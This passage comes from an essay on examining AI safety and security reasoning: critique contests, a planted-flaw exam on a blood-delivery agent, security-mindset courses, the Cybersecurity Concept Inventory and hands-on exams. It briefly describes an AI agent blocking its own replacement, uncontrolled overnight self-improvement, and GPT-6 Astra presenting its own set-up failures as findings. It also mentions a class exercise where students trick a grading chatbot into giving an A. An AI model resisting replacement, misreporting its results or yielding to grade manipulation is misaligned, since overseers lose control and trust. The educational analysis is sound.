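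The contest tested a narrow kind of safety reasoning. A method that would work in almost every realistic case could lose because of one imagined case in which it failed. Doing well therefore shows little about whether someone can judge which failures are likely.

### Contests for critics

AI-Plans has run contests in which participants criticise other people's work. *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon* announced the first, for August 2023, with a $500 prize fund. The judging criteria were accuracy in representing the plan, precision about the problem, clear communication, evidence, and novelty. According to *AI-Plans.com*, participants submitted more than 40 critiques to that contest and more than 70 to the next.

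In a later contest, participants had to argue in pairs before submitting anything. One person defended a criticism while the other questioned it, and after a day they swapped sides. This gives each participant practice in both roles, and it should weed out some bad objections before they reach the judges.

For the December 2023 contest, *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* lists judges including Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind. The organisers removed critics' names before the judging. Most judges gave separate marks out of ten for accuracy and communication, while Soares usually gave one overall rating. *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques* publishes the scores, including these for accuracy:

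| Subject of the critique | Kumar | Peter Park | Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | Anonymous lab researcher | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences (winner) | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 5 | 5 (overall) |
| Using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one | 9 | No mark | 7 | 4 | 2 (overall) |
| Proving mathematically that an AI system is safe | No mark | Declined | 8.5 | No mark | 0 |

Lorenzo Venieri won with an average of 7.5. Soares gave the lowest or joint lowest mark in all three cases, partly because he was looking for something different. He thought most of the critiques were shallow because they didn't consider whether a method would still work on AI capable of killing everyone.

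The critic argued that a mathematical proof might fail because the real world differs from the simplified world it describes. Segerie thought this was a good critique. Soares thought it was the wrong one, because he believed we could not prove any statement about a highly capable AI system that would convince us it was safe. The judges disagreed about what the main problem was, so a more detailed rubric for accuracy might not have brought their marks closer together.

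The method of averaging also affected the scores. The organisers averaged all the marks, so a judge who gave two marks counted twice as much as Soares, who gave one. The critique of weak models supervising stronger ones came third with an average of 6.3. If each judge had counted equally, it would have averaged 5.75.

Some criticisms also needed little knowledge of the plan. Two critiques of a paper about how AI agents learn rules objected that it ignored deceptive agents. Soares replied that people raise this objection very often. A critic could raise it against almost any paper, so one who doesn't explain how deception would change this paper's results may just be repeating the objection without understanding it.

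### Three planted flaws

An examiner can avoid some of these disagreements by writing a report with known flaws. Suppose candidates receive a one-page report that recommends using an AI agent to move blood between twelve hospitals. The agent's goal is to minimise how much blood expires unused.

> 1. The agent can't contact donors or patients, so it can affect them only through deliveries.
> 2. We tested the agent on simulated hospitals, using records from 40 ordinary weeks. No hospital ran out of blood, so the agent will not cause shortages.
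> 3. Two copies of the same AI model check every delivery. In tests, each copy missed 1% of dangerous deliveries, so both will miss only 1 in 10,000.
> 4. No hospital can receive more than 40 units a day, so one mistake can't empty the central store.
> 5. A pharmacist watches a dashboard of blood stocks, which the agent keeps up to date, and can stop the agent if stocks run low.
> 6. If the pharmacist stops the agent, staff will order blood by telephone, as they do now.
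>
> The agent is therefore safe to use.

The examiner planted flaws in steps 2, 3 and 5:

- **Step 2** leaves out emergencies. They are when low stocks matter most, and the agent's goal rewards keeping stocks low.
- **Step 3** assumes that the two copies make independent mistakes. Identical copies will tend to miss the same deliveries, so both could miss nearly 1 in 100.
- **Step 5** depends on the agent's own figures. If they are wrong, the pharmacist may see no reason to stop it.

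Each flaw is worth four marks: one for identifying the step, one for explaining why its reasoning fails, one for describing how somebody could get hurt, and one for proposing a fix or a useful test. Candidates lose a mark for each groundless objection to a sound step, so someone who simply calls every step doubtful gains three marks and loses three. Candidates can earn up to two extra marks for finding a real flaw that the examiner missed.

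| What the candidate writes | Marks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Step 2 covers only ordinary weeks. The agent saves blood by running down stocks, so a hospital could run out after a train crash. Repeat the test with the worst days of the last ten years." | 4 | Meets all four requirements |
| "Step 3 should use three copies." | 1 | Identifies the right step, but a third copy would share the same blind spots |
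| "The agent may seek power because of instrumental convergence." | 0 | Could apply to any agent and misses the problem with the dashboard |
| "The limit in step 4 could kill people if one hospital needs 60 units after a crash." | 2 | The examiner thought this step was sound, but the objection is correct |

The candidate scores 7 out of 12. The examiner should then correct the answer key and check whether anyone else made the point about step 4. Asking a few experts to criticize the page beforehand would reveal many such points.

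Graders using this key don't have to agree about the greatest danger from AI, so they should agree on marks more often than the December judges did. The examiner could check this by having two people mark the same answers. Candidates shouldn't know how many flaws to expect, and some pages should have none, so that people who always report three flaws don't score well.

Candidates who practise on many pages will learn to look for untested conditions, shared mistakes and supervisors who depend on the system they supervise, so examiners need to keep inventing other kinds of flaw. They also need to leave important things out of some pages, because the worst fault in a real plan may be an omission. If they removed step 6, for example, the plan would include no way for the hospitals to get blood once the agent was switched off.

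Even then, the exercise covers only flaws that somebody already understands. A candidate could do well on it and still miss a problem that nobody has noticed yet.

### Time, blind spots and help

Good critics are scarce. *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans* appealed for judges after participants in the first AI-Plans contest had already narrowed their critiques down to 11. Suppose two experts each spend two hours criticising a candidate's report and one hour judging the reply. That would take 720 hours for 120 fellows and 13,200 hours for MATS's 2,200 summer applicants, more than four times as long as having four readers mark each of the applicants' essays. A grader with a key might mark a planted-flaw answer in 15 minutes, so having two graders mark all 2,200 answers would take 1,100 hours in total. The full exchange is probably practical only for finalists.

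Critics may also share the author's blind spots. MATS had its own alumni grade the winter plans, and people who have learned the same arguments may all accept the same doubtful threat model. Sceptical outsiders would help, as with essays, but would probably make the marks less consistent. The field's small size also causes conflicts of interest. Park declined to mark the critique about mathematical proof because Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper it criticised, was his mentor.

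Help from other people makes it hard to tell whose understanding a report shows. MATS encourages fellows to consult their mentors, lets them get feedback from peers, and allows a team to submit one plan. This is sensible for research, but a fellow with a clear-thinking mentor may score higher than other fellows without understanding more than they do. A teammate who contributed little can benefit in the same way.

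An examiner can let a team work together and still assess each member by giving each one a different objection to answer alone. For the crane report, one member might have to explain what happens if the agent can leave itself notes, and another what happens if replacing it delays no ships. An oral defence would also show what each member understands, and could help check who wrote the report.

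## Can an exam test whether someone thinks like an attacker?

An exam can show whether people can find weaknesses in a system when asked, but it can't easily show whether they would have looked unprompted, which often matters more at work. Multiple-choice questions can reveal common misconceptions about security, and hands-on exams can show whether a candidate can break a real system, but in both cases candidates know there is something to find.

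### Noticing without a prompt

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the computer security expert Bruce Schneier describes a habit of looking at any system and wondering how someone could make it fail. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding no ants, only a card to fill in with an address and send to the company. His friend was surprised that the company would mail live ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would mail them to anyone he named.

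Some readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another replied that engineers mostly consider unintended failures, such as lightning striking a power line, while security professionals consider failures someone causes on purpose. This is roughly the difference between safety and security reasoning.

Schneier suspects that the mindset is much harder to teach than technical knowledge. Tadayoshi Kohno tried to teach it at the University of Washington by encouraging students to post security reviews of everyday things, including smart pill boxes, traffic lights and dorm rooms. One student had collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name. She worked out how a thief might do the same, and asked whether the lax security could still make sense for the dealership. Schneier had questions about her analysis, but thought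 the important thing was that she had noticed the problem.

These reviews are better evidence of noticing than most exam answers, because the students had to find their own subjects. They are also hard to grade, because a student can borrow an idea from a friend, and a grader has to decide whether a flaw in a pill box is worth more than a flaw in a traffic light. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* avoids the second problem by giving three points for posting an observation before the midterm break and three for posting another after it. This makes students practise, but the score only measures whether they posted.

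Examiners who ask people to look for weaknesses also need to set limits. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington (2009), students on Kohno's course had to sign a code of ethics to get any grade above zero.

### Blocking attacks or removing assumptions

Yudkowsky thinks imagining attacks is the easier half of the skill. His fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) uses "ordinary paranoia" for the habit of thinking of attacks and blocking each one. The harder half, he thinks, is guarding against mistakes in your own reasoning by designing the system so that its security depends on fewer assumptions.

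His main example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid, worried that an attacker will read the password file, encrypts it and hides the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may find a way to make it do so. Hiding more keys in more places doesn't help much, because an attacker who can reach two of them can probably reach the rest. The report on blood deliveries contains the same mistake, since two copies of one AI model are counted there as independent checks.

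A better design stores only a hash of each password, which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. The computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still has no password to type, so the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

An examiner can mark candidates on this distinction by asking what each defence relies on. Suppose someone might email fake orders to the port's crane agent. One candidate suggests blocking unknown senders, filtering suspicious phrases and having a second AI model read every message. Another suggests preventing emails from ever changing the schedule and requiring an employee to enter each change in a separate system.

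A rubric that counted defences would favour the first candidate, who has three, over the second, who has one, even though all three rely on something recognising a fake email. A four-mark rubric could give one mark for a defence that would stop some fake orders, one for stating what it assumes, and two for a change that makes such an assumption unnecessary. The first candidate would get one mark, and the second would get three, or all four if they added that their design assumes nobody steals an employee's login.

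Candidates may state assumptions too vaguely for anyone to check. Yudkowsky's remedy is to ban words such as "enough" and "too hard," which describe what the designer wants instead of what is true. "Nobody can guess the password" then becomes two claims:

- **Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy.** If so, guessing one is like picking the right item from 2⁵⁰, or about 1,100 trillion, equally likely possibilities.
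- **No attacker gets more than a trillion tries.** This holds if each connection allows one try per second, the attack lasts less than a month and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections, because 2.6 million seconds times 300,000 is about 780 billion.

Together, the claims put the attacker's chance of success below one in a thousand. A grader can check the arithmetic and question each number, for example by asking whether an attacker might have a million connections.

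Yudkowsky says he is only guessing that this exercise trains the deeper skill. He also warns that two true assumptions are better than one false one, so graders shouldn't just count assumptions. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he worries that people with only ordinary paranoia can't tell who has the deeper skill. If he is right, some graders will prefer the candidate with three email filters unless the rubric is very explicit.

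### The exam that students had to cheat on

*Embracing the Kobayashi Maru* (Conti and Caroland, 2011) describes an exam for a US government course on cyber warfare. The instructors gave students little warning that they would have to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory. When the students protested, the instructors said they expected them to cheat, alone or together, but would fail anyone they caught. The exam was meant to get people who had always followed classroom rules to examine the classroom as an adversary would.

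The instructors caught none of the 20 students. One student won a prize for the best method by making a false textbook cover with the digits in place of some of the text. The instructors hadn't supplied any exam paper, so another student handed in a sheet he had filled out beforehand. A third memorised ten digits and made up the other 90, correctly guessing that nobody would check them.

The exercise was a good lesson but a poor test. Everyone passed, so the result didn't distinguish between students, and the instructors admit that they didn't try very hard to catch anyone. The number of correct digits was also a poor measure of skill, since the student who made up 90 digits had found a real weakness in the marking.

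The exam also didn't test whether students would think of cheating unprompted. Conti and Caroland considered letting students work out for themselves that they had to cheat, but decided this would be unfair and most would fail. They gave students little notice of the exam to add stress and to keep them from memorizing the digits.

Later versions of the exam surprised students much less. A notice for Temple University's *Pi Quiz due in class on Tuesday, September 4th* told students in advance to cheat. *Teaching Adversarial Thinking by Having Students Circumvent Exam Rules*, by Bowden, Chothia and colleagues, describes a University of Birmingham exam in which students had to write 60 digits. The instructors gave them two weeks to prepare and published rules with deliberate gaps. For example, students had to stay in their seats "once seated," so anyone who never sat down could walk around.

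All 86 students passed. Of the 64 who later described their methods, 48 had used a loophole, including one who baked a pie with the digits encoded in it. So the exercise doesn't have to be a surprise to get students thinking about how rules fail.

The exam doesn't reliably show who can think like an attacker alone. Nine of the 64 students picked up their solution from someone else in the room, and four had memorised the digits. Students considering the course for the following year had already begun to plan their own methods. Bowden and colleagues suggest adding a question that students first see in the exam room, so that they can't bring the answer with them. Students could still reuse a method of getting answers into the room that had worked the year before.

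### Misconceptions as wrong answers

The Cybersecurity Concept Inventory is a 25-question multiple-choice test for students who have taken a first course in security. To write it, Sherman, Herman and colleagues first asked a panel of experts which ideas mattered most (*Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity*, 2020). The experts settled on five: finding vulnerabilities, identifying attacks, devising defences, identifying security goals, and working out who might attack what.

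The team then interviewed 26 students for an hour each about short scenarios. In one, Bob gets an email from his manager Alice, who is abroad to present a new product. She writes that the airline has lost her luggage and asks him to send the technical specifications. Some students said Bob should email the specifications, without considering that somebody else might have written the message. Others would have checked that the message was from Alice but then sent the specifications unencrypted.

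Where possible, the team used mistakes like these as the wrong options on the test. *Validating a Concept Inventory for Cybersecurity* (Offenberger, 2019) gives two other examples, the beliefs that encryption protects against almost any threat and that threats come only from outside an organisation. Offenberger tried the test on 142 students and found that it might be too hard, so the team revised it.

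Poulsen, Herman and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, gave the revised inventory to 354 students from 29 colleges and universities. Its reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.78. Depending on the question, between 19% and 68% of students answered correctly. The average score works out to about 11 out of 25, compared with 5 from guessing.

On six questions, more students chose a particular wrong answer than the right one. In one, Bob receives an order to buy shares, digitally signed with Alice's key. The shares fall sharply, and Alice denies signing the order, pointing out that Charlie has forged her signature before. Students had to choose how Charlie most likely did it. The most popular answer, chosen by 122 students, was that he copied her signature from an old order. But a digital signature is calculated from the document it signs, so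 it won't be valid for a different one. The correct answer, chosen by 119 students, is that Alice gave Charlie her key. She has a motive to lie because she wants to get out of the purchase.

A companion test, the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment, covers the same five ideas for students finishing a degree or track in security. *Instructions for Taking the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory (CCA)*, by Sherman, Golaszewski and colleagues, describes it as a test of general security reasoning more than specific technical knowledge. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment* (2023) reports results from 193 students at seven colleges and universities and calls the test difficult. According to UMBC's *Prof. Sherman & colleagues win SIGSCE best paper award*, it gives more information about above-average students than similar tests do.

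These questions test some adversarial thinking. The share order question requires students to suspect the apparent victim, which is unusual in a multiple-choice test. But a student who gets it wrong may be too trusting or may just not know how digital signatures work, and the score doesn't show which. The team had some students reason aloud during the test to find out why they chose their answers, but most had difficulty explaining them.

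Multiple-choice questions can also reveal dangers that students might not have noticed themselves. A student who hears about Alice's luggage and is asked what Bob should do may not think of an impostor. If one of five options is "someone pretending to be Alice," the student only has to recognise the danger.

Multiple-choice questions can penalise people for asking what a scenario leaves out, a habit Yudkowsky wants to encourage. Sherman and colleagues told students not to make assumptions beyond those in the scenario, because otherwise several answers might be defensible. When experts disagreed with the answer key, the reason was usually an assumption they had added. The instruction makes the marking fairer, but a security professional who worked that way would miss a lot.

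Several employers told the team they wanted a test like this for hiring, but Sherman and colleagues say they neither designed nor validated theirs for that purpose. They built it to compare ways of teaching, so they didn't need to keep the questions secure or write new ones for each sitting. An alpha of 0.78 also implies that the typical error in one person's score is nearly half the standard deviation of all the scores, which is a lot for a hiring decision.

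### Testing a live system

Conventional security has had hands-on exams for years. In the OSCP exam, which Poulsen and colleagues describe as a 24-hour practical test, candidates look for weaknesses in computer systems by trying, with permission, to break into them. In 2025 and 2026, people could also take hands-on exams in AI security, where they tested a live AI system and wrote a report for examiners to grade.

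Brinnae Bent uses the idea in a course at Duke University. In her assignment "Hack Your Grade," students try to get an A from a chatbot instructed not to give any, according to OpenAI's *the assignment was to hack the grader*. This is a class exercise, not a professional exam, but it has the format's main advantage. Students succeed if the chatbot gives them an A, so they can use a method that Bent never thought of. A multiple-choice test gives no credit for an idea that isn't among the options.

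However, a student could also succeed by copying a message that worked for a classmate. Requiring a written report makes copying less useful, because the student has to explain why the system failed. An exam could give candidates eight hours with a copy of the crane agent and four hours to write a report. Examiners could award 40 marks for weaknesses they can reproduce and 60 for the report, which would cover what the port wrongly assumed, how much harm could result, and what change would remove the need for the assumption.

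Candidates should also earn marks for reporting failures that did no damage. Suppose the agent shows a candidate another port's timetable. An ordinary paranoid might see no harm in this and go back to trying to move a crane. Yudkowsky points out that the developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, treat any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. A crash shows that they were wrong about how their system behaves. A candidate who reports the timetable and explains that the agent evidently doesn't keep customers' data separate has probably understood more than one who leaves it out.

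Luck matters more here than in a written exam, partly because an AI system may respond differently to the same input. If a weakness shows up in 30% of attempts, a candidate who tries once has a 70% chance of missing it, and one who tries five times has a 17% chance. Examiners could ask candidates to report how often each test succeeded, which would reward those who repeat their tests.

Scores would also depend on luck in the choice of system. Students took an average of 45 minutes to answer the Concept Inventory's 25 questions, which cover topics from encryption to insider threats. In the crane exam, candidates would spend a whole day on one system, so someone who had worked with similar software would have a large advantage. A longer time limit would help other candidates catch up, but it would also favour people with stamina and free time.

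Poulsen and colleagues knew of no scientific study of the OSCP or the other security certifications they list, including the multiple-choice ones. A hands-on exam looks more like the job than a question about digital signatures does, but that alone doesn't show its scores are more accurate.

### Systems that don't exist yet

Candidates can attack only existing systems, but much of the worry about AI risk is about more capable ones. Yudkowsky's dialogue contains the best argument that the skill would carry over. He thinks security is hard because something is searching for the rare cases where a system misbehaves, and that it matters less whether that something is a human enemy.

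He illustrates this with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, random inputs will practically never trigger the misbehavior, but someone who understands the program may find one that does. An AI system that searches widely for ways to reach its goal could also find cases its designers missed, even if nobody is attacking it.

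The same remedy can also apply to AI. Yudkowsky recalls discussing how to stop an AI system from improving itself too much overnight, while nobody was watching. The other person thought such fast improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the system should measure its own improvement and pause at a set limit until a programmer has checked it. The designers then don't have to guess how fast the system might improve, just as designers who hash passwords don't have to guess whether someone will read the password file. They still have to assume that the pause will work, but that is a smaller assumption.

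However, someone can pass a hands-on exam by knowing the weaknesses of current systems, and those weaknesses will change. In the sequel, Yudkowsky says ordinary paranoia may be adequate for a simple system, where people can look up the usual precautions, but not for a new kind of system whose precautions nobody has invented yet. A test that mainly rewards finding known types of weakness would select people for the easier job of securing simple systems.

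Experience can also mislead. Poulsen and colleagues suspect that students chose the copied signature because they assumed that digital signatures work like ink ones. A person who spent years breaking chatbots may similarly assume that AI systems fail when an outsider sends them something harmful. But the crane agent could block its own replacement without any outsider involved. People who are used to intelligent adversaries may also make the opposite mistake and see one in a system that has no stake in what happens after Friday.

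The habit of asking what a design relies on seems more likely to carry over than knowledge of particular weaknesses, because it doesn't depend on how the system works. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI. A researcher could give the crane question, without mentioning an attacker, to people who have passed a hands-on exam and to equally experienced engineers who haven't taken one. If the first group wrote mostly about hackers and forgot to ask what the agent itself had reason to do, their training would have misled them.

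## How do the tests hold up when candidates can use AI?

Current AI models can answer most written questions that have a known answer, so examiners can no longer tell whether a score on an unsupervised written test reflects the candidate's understanding or a model's. Examiners can supervise the test, question candidates about their own work, set problems that models handle badly, or allow AI and judge what candidates do with it. Anthropic has combined the last two approaches in a test for job applicants, and had to keep replacing the test as its models improved.

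### What a model can do for a candidate

Transfer questions guard against memorised answers but do little against AI use, because a model can also reason about a new case. A current model would probably do well on all four questions about instrumental convergence, including the one about the cranes, and find most of the planted flaws in the report on blood deliveries.

According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, from its index of model performance in September 2026 because the test was saturated. The best models still get some questions with known answers wrong. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the two models scored 57% and 65% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard expert questions. But few candidates could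 answer those questions either, so they would be no use in a certificate exam.

Models do worse on open-ended work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models tasks that its own staff do and marked the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

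*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

These weaknesses are of limited help to an examiner. Work that meets 82% of what Epoch expects of an employee may be better than most fellowship applicants could produce, so a weak candidate could still gain by submitting it. The weaknesses are also shrinking. Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research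 tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

MATS gives applicants three to five hours for its coding assessment, which is in the same range. The comparison is rough because the agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

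### AI use in MATS applications

For its summer 2026 round, MATS offered many applicants an optional test of research taste, or judgement about which research is worth doing. Those who took it evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. MATS marked 24 of the 393 test-takers as having misused AI.

According to MATS, those 24 averaged 64.2, compared with 64.4 for the 55 applicants in the top tier. The top tier's average was bound to be high because the tier includes only people who exceeded the graders' expectations. A fairer comparison is with all 369 other applicants, who averaged about 50.5.

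Only 3 of the 24 appeared on a mentor group's ranked list, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top tier. MATS concludes that mentors looked beyond the score when there was evidence of misuse. That protected the programme only against the misuse it noticed. If MATS caught half the cases, another 24 people kept their scores, and many of them are probably in the top tier. MATS doesn't explain how it identified misuse, so outsiders can't estimate how many cases it missed or wrongly identified.

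MATS also ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. In MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, an answer counts as flagged if it scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated). Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. The rate varied widely between questions:

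| Kind of answer | Answers checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Technical governance questions | 347 | 51% |
| Policy and strategy questions | 407 | 43% |
| Empirical research questions | 1,588 | 35% |
| Reasons for the applicant's top three choices | 1,977 | 22% |
| Writing samples | 685 | 9% |

Writing samples have the lowest rate of AI use, perhaps because some applicants sent older work. The technical governance questions, which are for people who want to do technical work that supports AI policy, have the highest. Anyone marking those answers as evidence of understanding should assume a model helped with many of them.

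Applicants whose reasons for their top three choices were flagged did worse. About 5% of them made a ranked list, compared with 10% of those whose reasons scored zero. MATS can't tell whether reviewers penalised writing that sounded like AI or whether the answers were weaker. It suggests giving applicants a clearer policy in advance, which would be fairer to people who didn't realise that using AI could count against them.

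### Why a flag is not proof

Detectors sometimes flag human writing, and the less AI writing there is, the larger the share of flags that are mistakes. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written answers (a made-up rate), up to 7 of its roughly 63 flags on the 685 writing samples would be wrong, or about one in nine. Among the technical governance answers, at most about one flag in fifty would be wrong. A flag on a writing sample would therefore be weaker evidence of AI writing than the same flag on a governance answer.

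Checking several answers from each person increases the risk of a false flag. Pangram checked an average of 2.4 answers per applicant, so a 1% error rate per answer would become more than 2% per honest applicant. About 30 of the 772 flagged applicants would then have written everything themselves. This would hardly change the estimate that about 37% of applicants submitted AI-generated text, but if MATS rejected everyone with a flag, it would reject those 30 people by mistake.

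Some flagged applicants may have used AI only to correct their English. MATS warns that false positives are a particular risk for non-native speakers who edit their writing with ChatGPT or Grammarly. The scores give little help in identifying these applicants, because there are almost no middling scores that might indicate light editing. Of the 1,977 explanations of applicants' top three choices, 1,546 scored zero, 430 scored at least 0.9, and only one fell in between.

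The absence of a flag from an AI detector is also weak evidence that the candidate did the reasoning. Detectors examine the wording, so they can miss a candidate who gets an argument from a model and explains it in their own words.

Human readers may be no better. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) cites a controlled study in which untrained readers did no better than chance at identifying text by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Brief training raised their accuracy to about 55%. If half the texts were AI-written and a reader was 55% accurate on both kinds, 45 of every 100 accusations would be false. Readers have seen a lot more AI writing since that study, but models have also become better writers. Graders who are confident they can spot AI text should test themselves on texts whose origin is known.

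Ipeirotis and Rizakos think AI detectors fail so often that responsible institutions have largely stopped using them, whereas MATS calls one detector, Pangram, cheap and a decent signal. A sensible compromise is to let a flag prompt a conversation with the candidate but never decide the result. It would be fairer to have that conversation with every finalist, since some unflagged candidates will have used AI too.

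### Supervised exams

Supervision is the most direct way to make sure candidates write their own answers, and four of the five professional certificates described earlier require it. Its main advantage over a detector is that a proctor can prevent misuse, so nobody has to prove it afterwards.

A ban on AI in unsupervised tests relies on candidates' honesty. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* asks applicants to complete take-home tests without AI unless told otherwise. Candidates who obey such a ban may lose to candidates who don't, so an unenforceable ban may be worse than none. The guidance also forbids AI in live interviews by default, but there an interviewer has at least some chance of noticing it.

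Supervision rules out long and realistic work, such as writing a 25-page research paper or reproducing an experiment that takes a week. Ipeirotis and Rizakos rejected closed-book exams for their course because open-ended questions about students' projects don't work under a time limit and without materials.

An examiner can keep the long assignment and add a short, supervised one on the same subject. Applicants who wrote about the crane agent at home could spend 45 minutes in a supervised room writing about the agent that assigns hospital beds. A large drop in quality would be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove that an applicant had relied on AI at home, because some people write badly under pressure and almost everyone writes better with a week to revise.

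### Asking candidates about their own text

Gecker (2026) reports that more American college professors are turning to oral exams. In Chris Schaffer's biomedical engineering class at Cornell University, students take an "oral defense" with an instructor, without a laptop or pen.

Oral questions can reveal whether candidates understand the choices made in the essays they submit. Suppose a candidate's essay says that the crane agent will try to block Friday's replacement. The examiner could ask which sentence the candidate would withdraw if the agent learned of the replacement only after it had happened. A candidate who worked out the argument will see that the agent would have no chance to interfere, though it may still have had a reason to. One who submitted a model's essay without studying it may not know which sentence to withdraw. A candidate could study the model's essay until they could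 answer any question about it, but by then they would understand it fairly well.

Human examiners are expensive, so Ipeirotis and Rizakos had AI conduct the exams in their product management course at New York University. They had noticed that many students who submitted thoughtful analyses could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. In the exam, one voice agent checked the student's identity, a second asked about the student's project, and a third discussed a case from the course. Three AI models then graded the transcript, and a human reviewed it if the models disagreed too much. Students had to record themselves on a webcam during the exam, partly to deter them from getting help.

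The system examined 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a 30-minute exam costs about $3.40 in total, compared with $25 for two human examiners each paid $25 an hour. At those rates, examining all 2,200 MATS summer applicants would cost about $7,500 with AI and $55,000 with human examiners. Writing a new exam also took the instructors four to eight hours.

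In the autumn, the AI examiner went wrong in several ways:

- **It asked several questions at once.** This happened in 31% of its questioning turns. A program that checked each turn and asked for a simpler version reduced the figure to 11% in the spring.
- **It interrupted people who were thinking.** After five seconds of silence it asked whether the student was still there. Raising the limit to 15 seconds did not solve the problem.
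- **It chose predictable cases.** The instructors told it to pick one of eight at random, but it gave six of the first seven students the same case, about the property company Zillow. After they removed that case, it gave 14 of the next 22 students one about predictive policing. Early students could have told later ones what to prepare. In the spring, ordinary code made the choice, and no case came up more than 22% of the time.

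In the autumn survey, 70% of students agreed that the oral exam tested their actual understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written exam. In the spring, the figures were 66% and 63%. One student said the difficulty was sometimes in expressing ideas in English under pressure rather than in knowing the material. This matters for international fellowships, because an oral exam may help non-native speakers whose writing a detector has wrongly flagged, but may also penalise them for speaking slowly.

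The trial did not establish how accurate the grades were. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all the autumn exams. The instructor was more lenient than two of the three models, but agreed with most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence for them. This was an informal check by someone who had already seen the models' reasons. Scores on designing experiments rose from 1.9 to 2.7 out of 4 after the course spent more time on the topic, as one would expect if the exam measured learning, but the students were different and the examiner had also improved.

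The trial also didn't directly test whether the exam identifies people who didn't do the work. A researcher could ask half of a group of volunteers to write an analysis and give the other half an AI-written one to study for an hour. Examiners would then question everyone without knowing who had written their own analysis. If they couldn't tell the two groups apart, either the questions would be too easy or an hour of study would be enough to understand the analysis.

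Follow-up questions also make scores harder to compare, because each candidate gets a different exam. Some of the New York students thought this was unfair. Examiners could ask everyone the same three questions first, score those separately, and use the follow-up questions mainly to check who wrote the text.

### Problems that models haven't seen

If questions are built on unpublished material, candidates can't find the answers online and models can't have memorised them. Artificial Analysis took a similar approach in September, when it raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45%, TRT Haber reports. But a model can still work out the answer once a candidate shows it the question.

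Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers, who make code run faster on AI chips, shows how hard it is to keep a test ahead of AI. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes the test's history. Candidates had four hours at home to speed up a program on a simulated chip. Anthropic allowed AI because engineers would use it on the job and because Hume expected long problems to be hard for a model to solve completely. More than 1,000 candidates took the test, and Anthropic hired dozens of them.

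By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude. The new Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume started a second, two-hour version of the test from the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. This version lasted several months. Then Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score after two hours.

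Hume first tried replacing the test with a new problem based on difficult work he had done at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 seemed to fail, but solved it when given longer to think. Engineers elsewhere had struggled with similar problems for years, so the model had probably learned the relevant tricks from their work. Hume then took inspiration from a series of programming games and wrote puzzles for an imaginary machine with a tiny, very odd set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed these puzzles. Candidates' early scores matched the quality of their previous work well.

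Hume regrets that the puzzles look much less like the job than the original test did. He also wondered how long they would last, and Anthropic has since released several more capable models.

His first replacement is a warning to anyone writing questions about AI risk. A model will recognise familiar flaws even in an unpublished safety plan, so examiners need unfamiliar ones, which are much harder to invent. Examiners should also try each question on the best available models before using it, and give the models more time than candidates will have.

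Current models would still fail to solve a sufficiently hard research problem. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a machine learning technique as good as one in a paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. But nearly all candidates would fail such a problem too, so examiners couldn't use it to distinguish between them.

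### Allowing AI and judging the result

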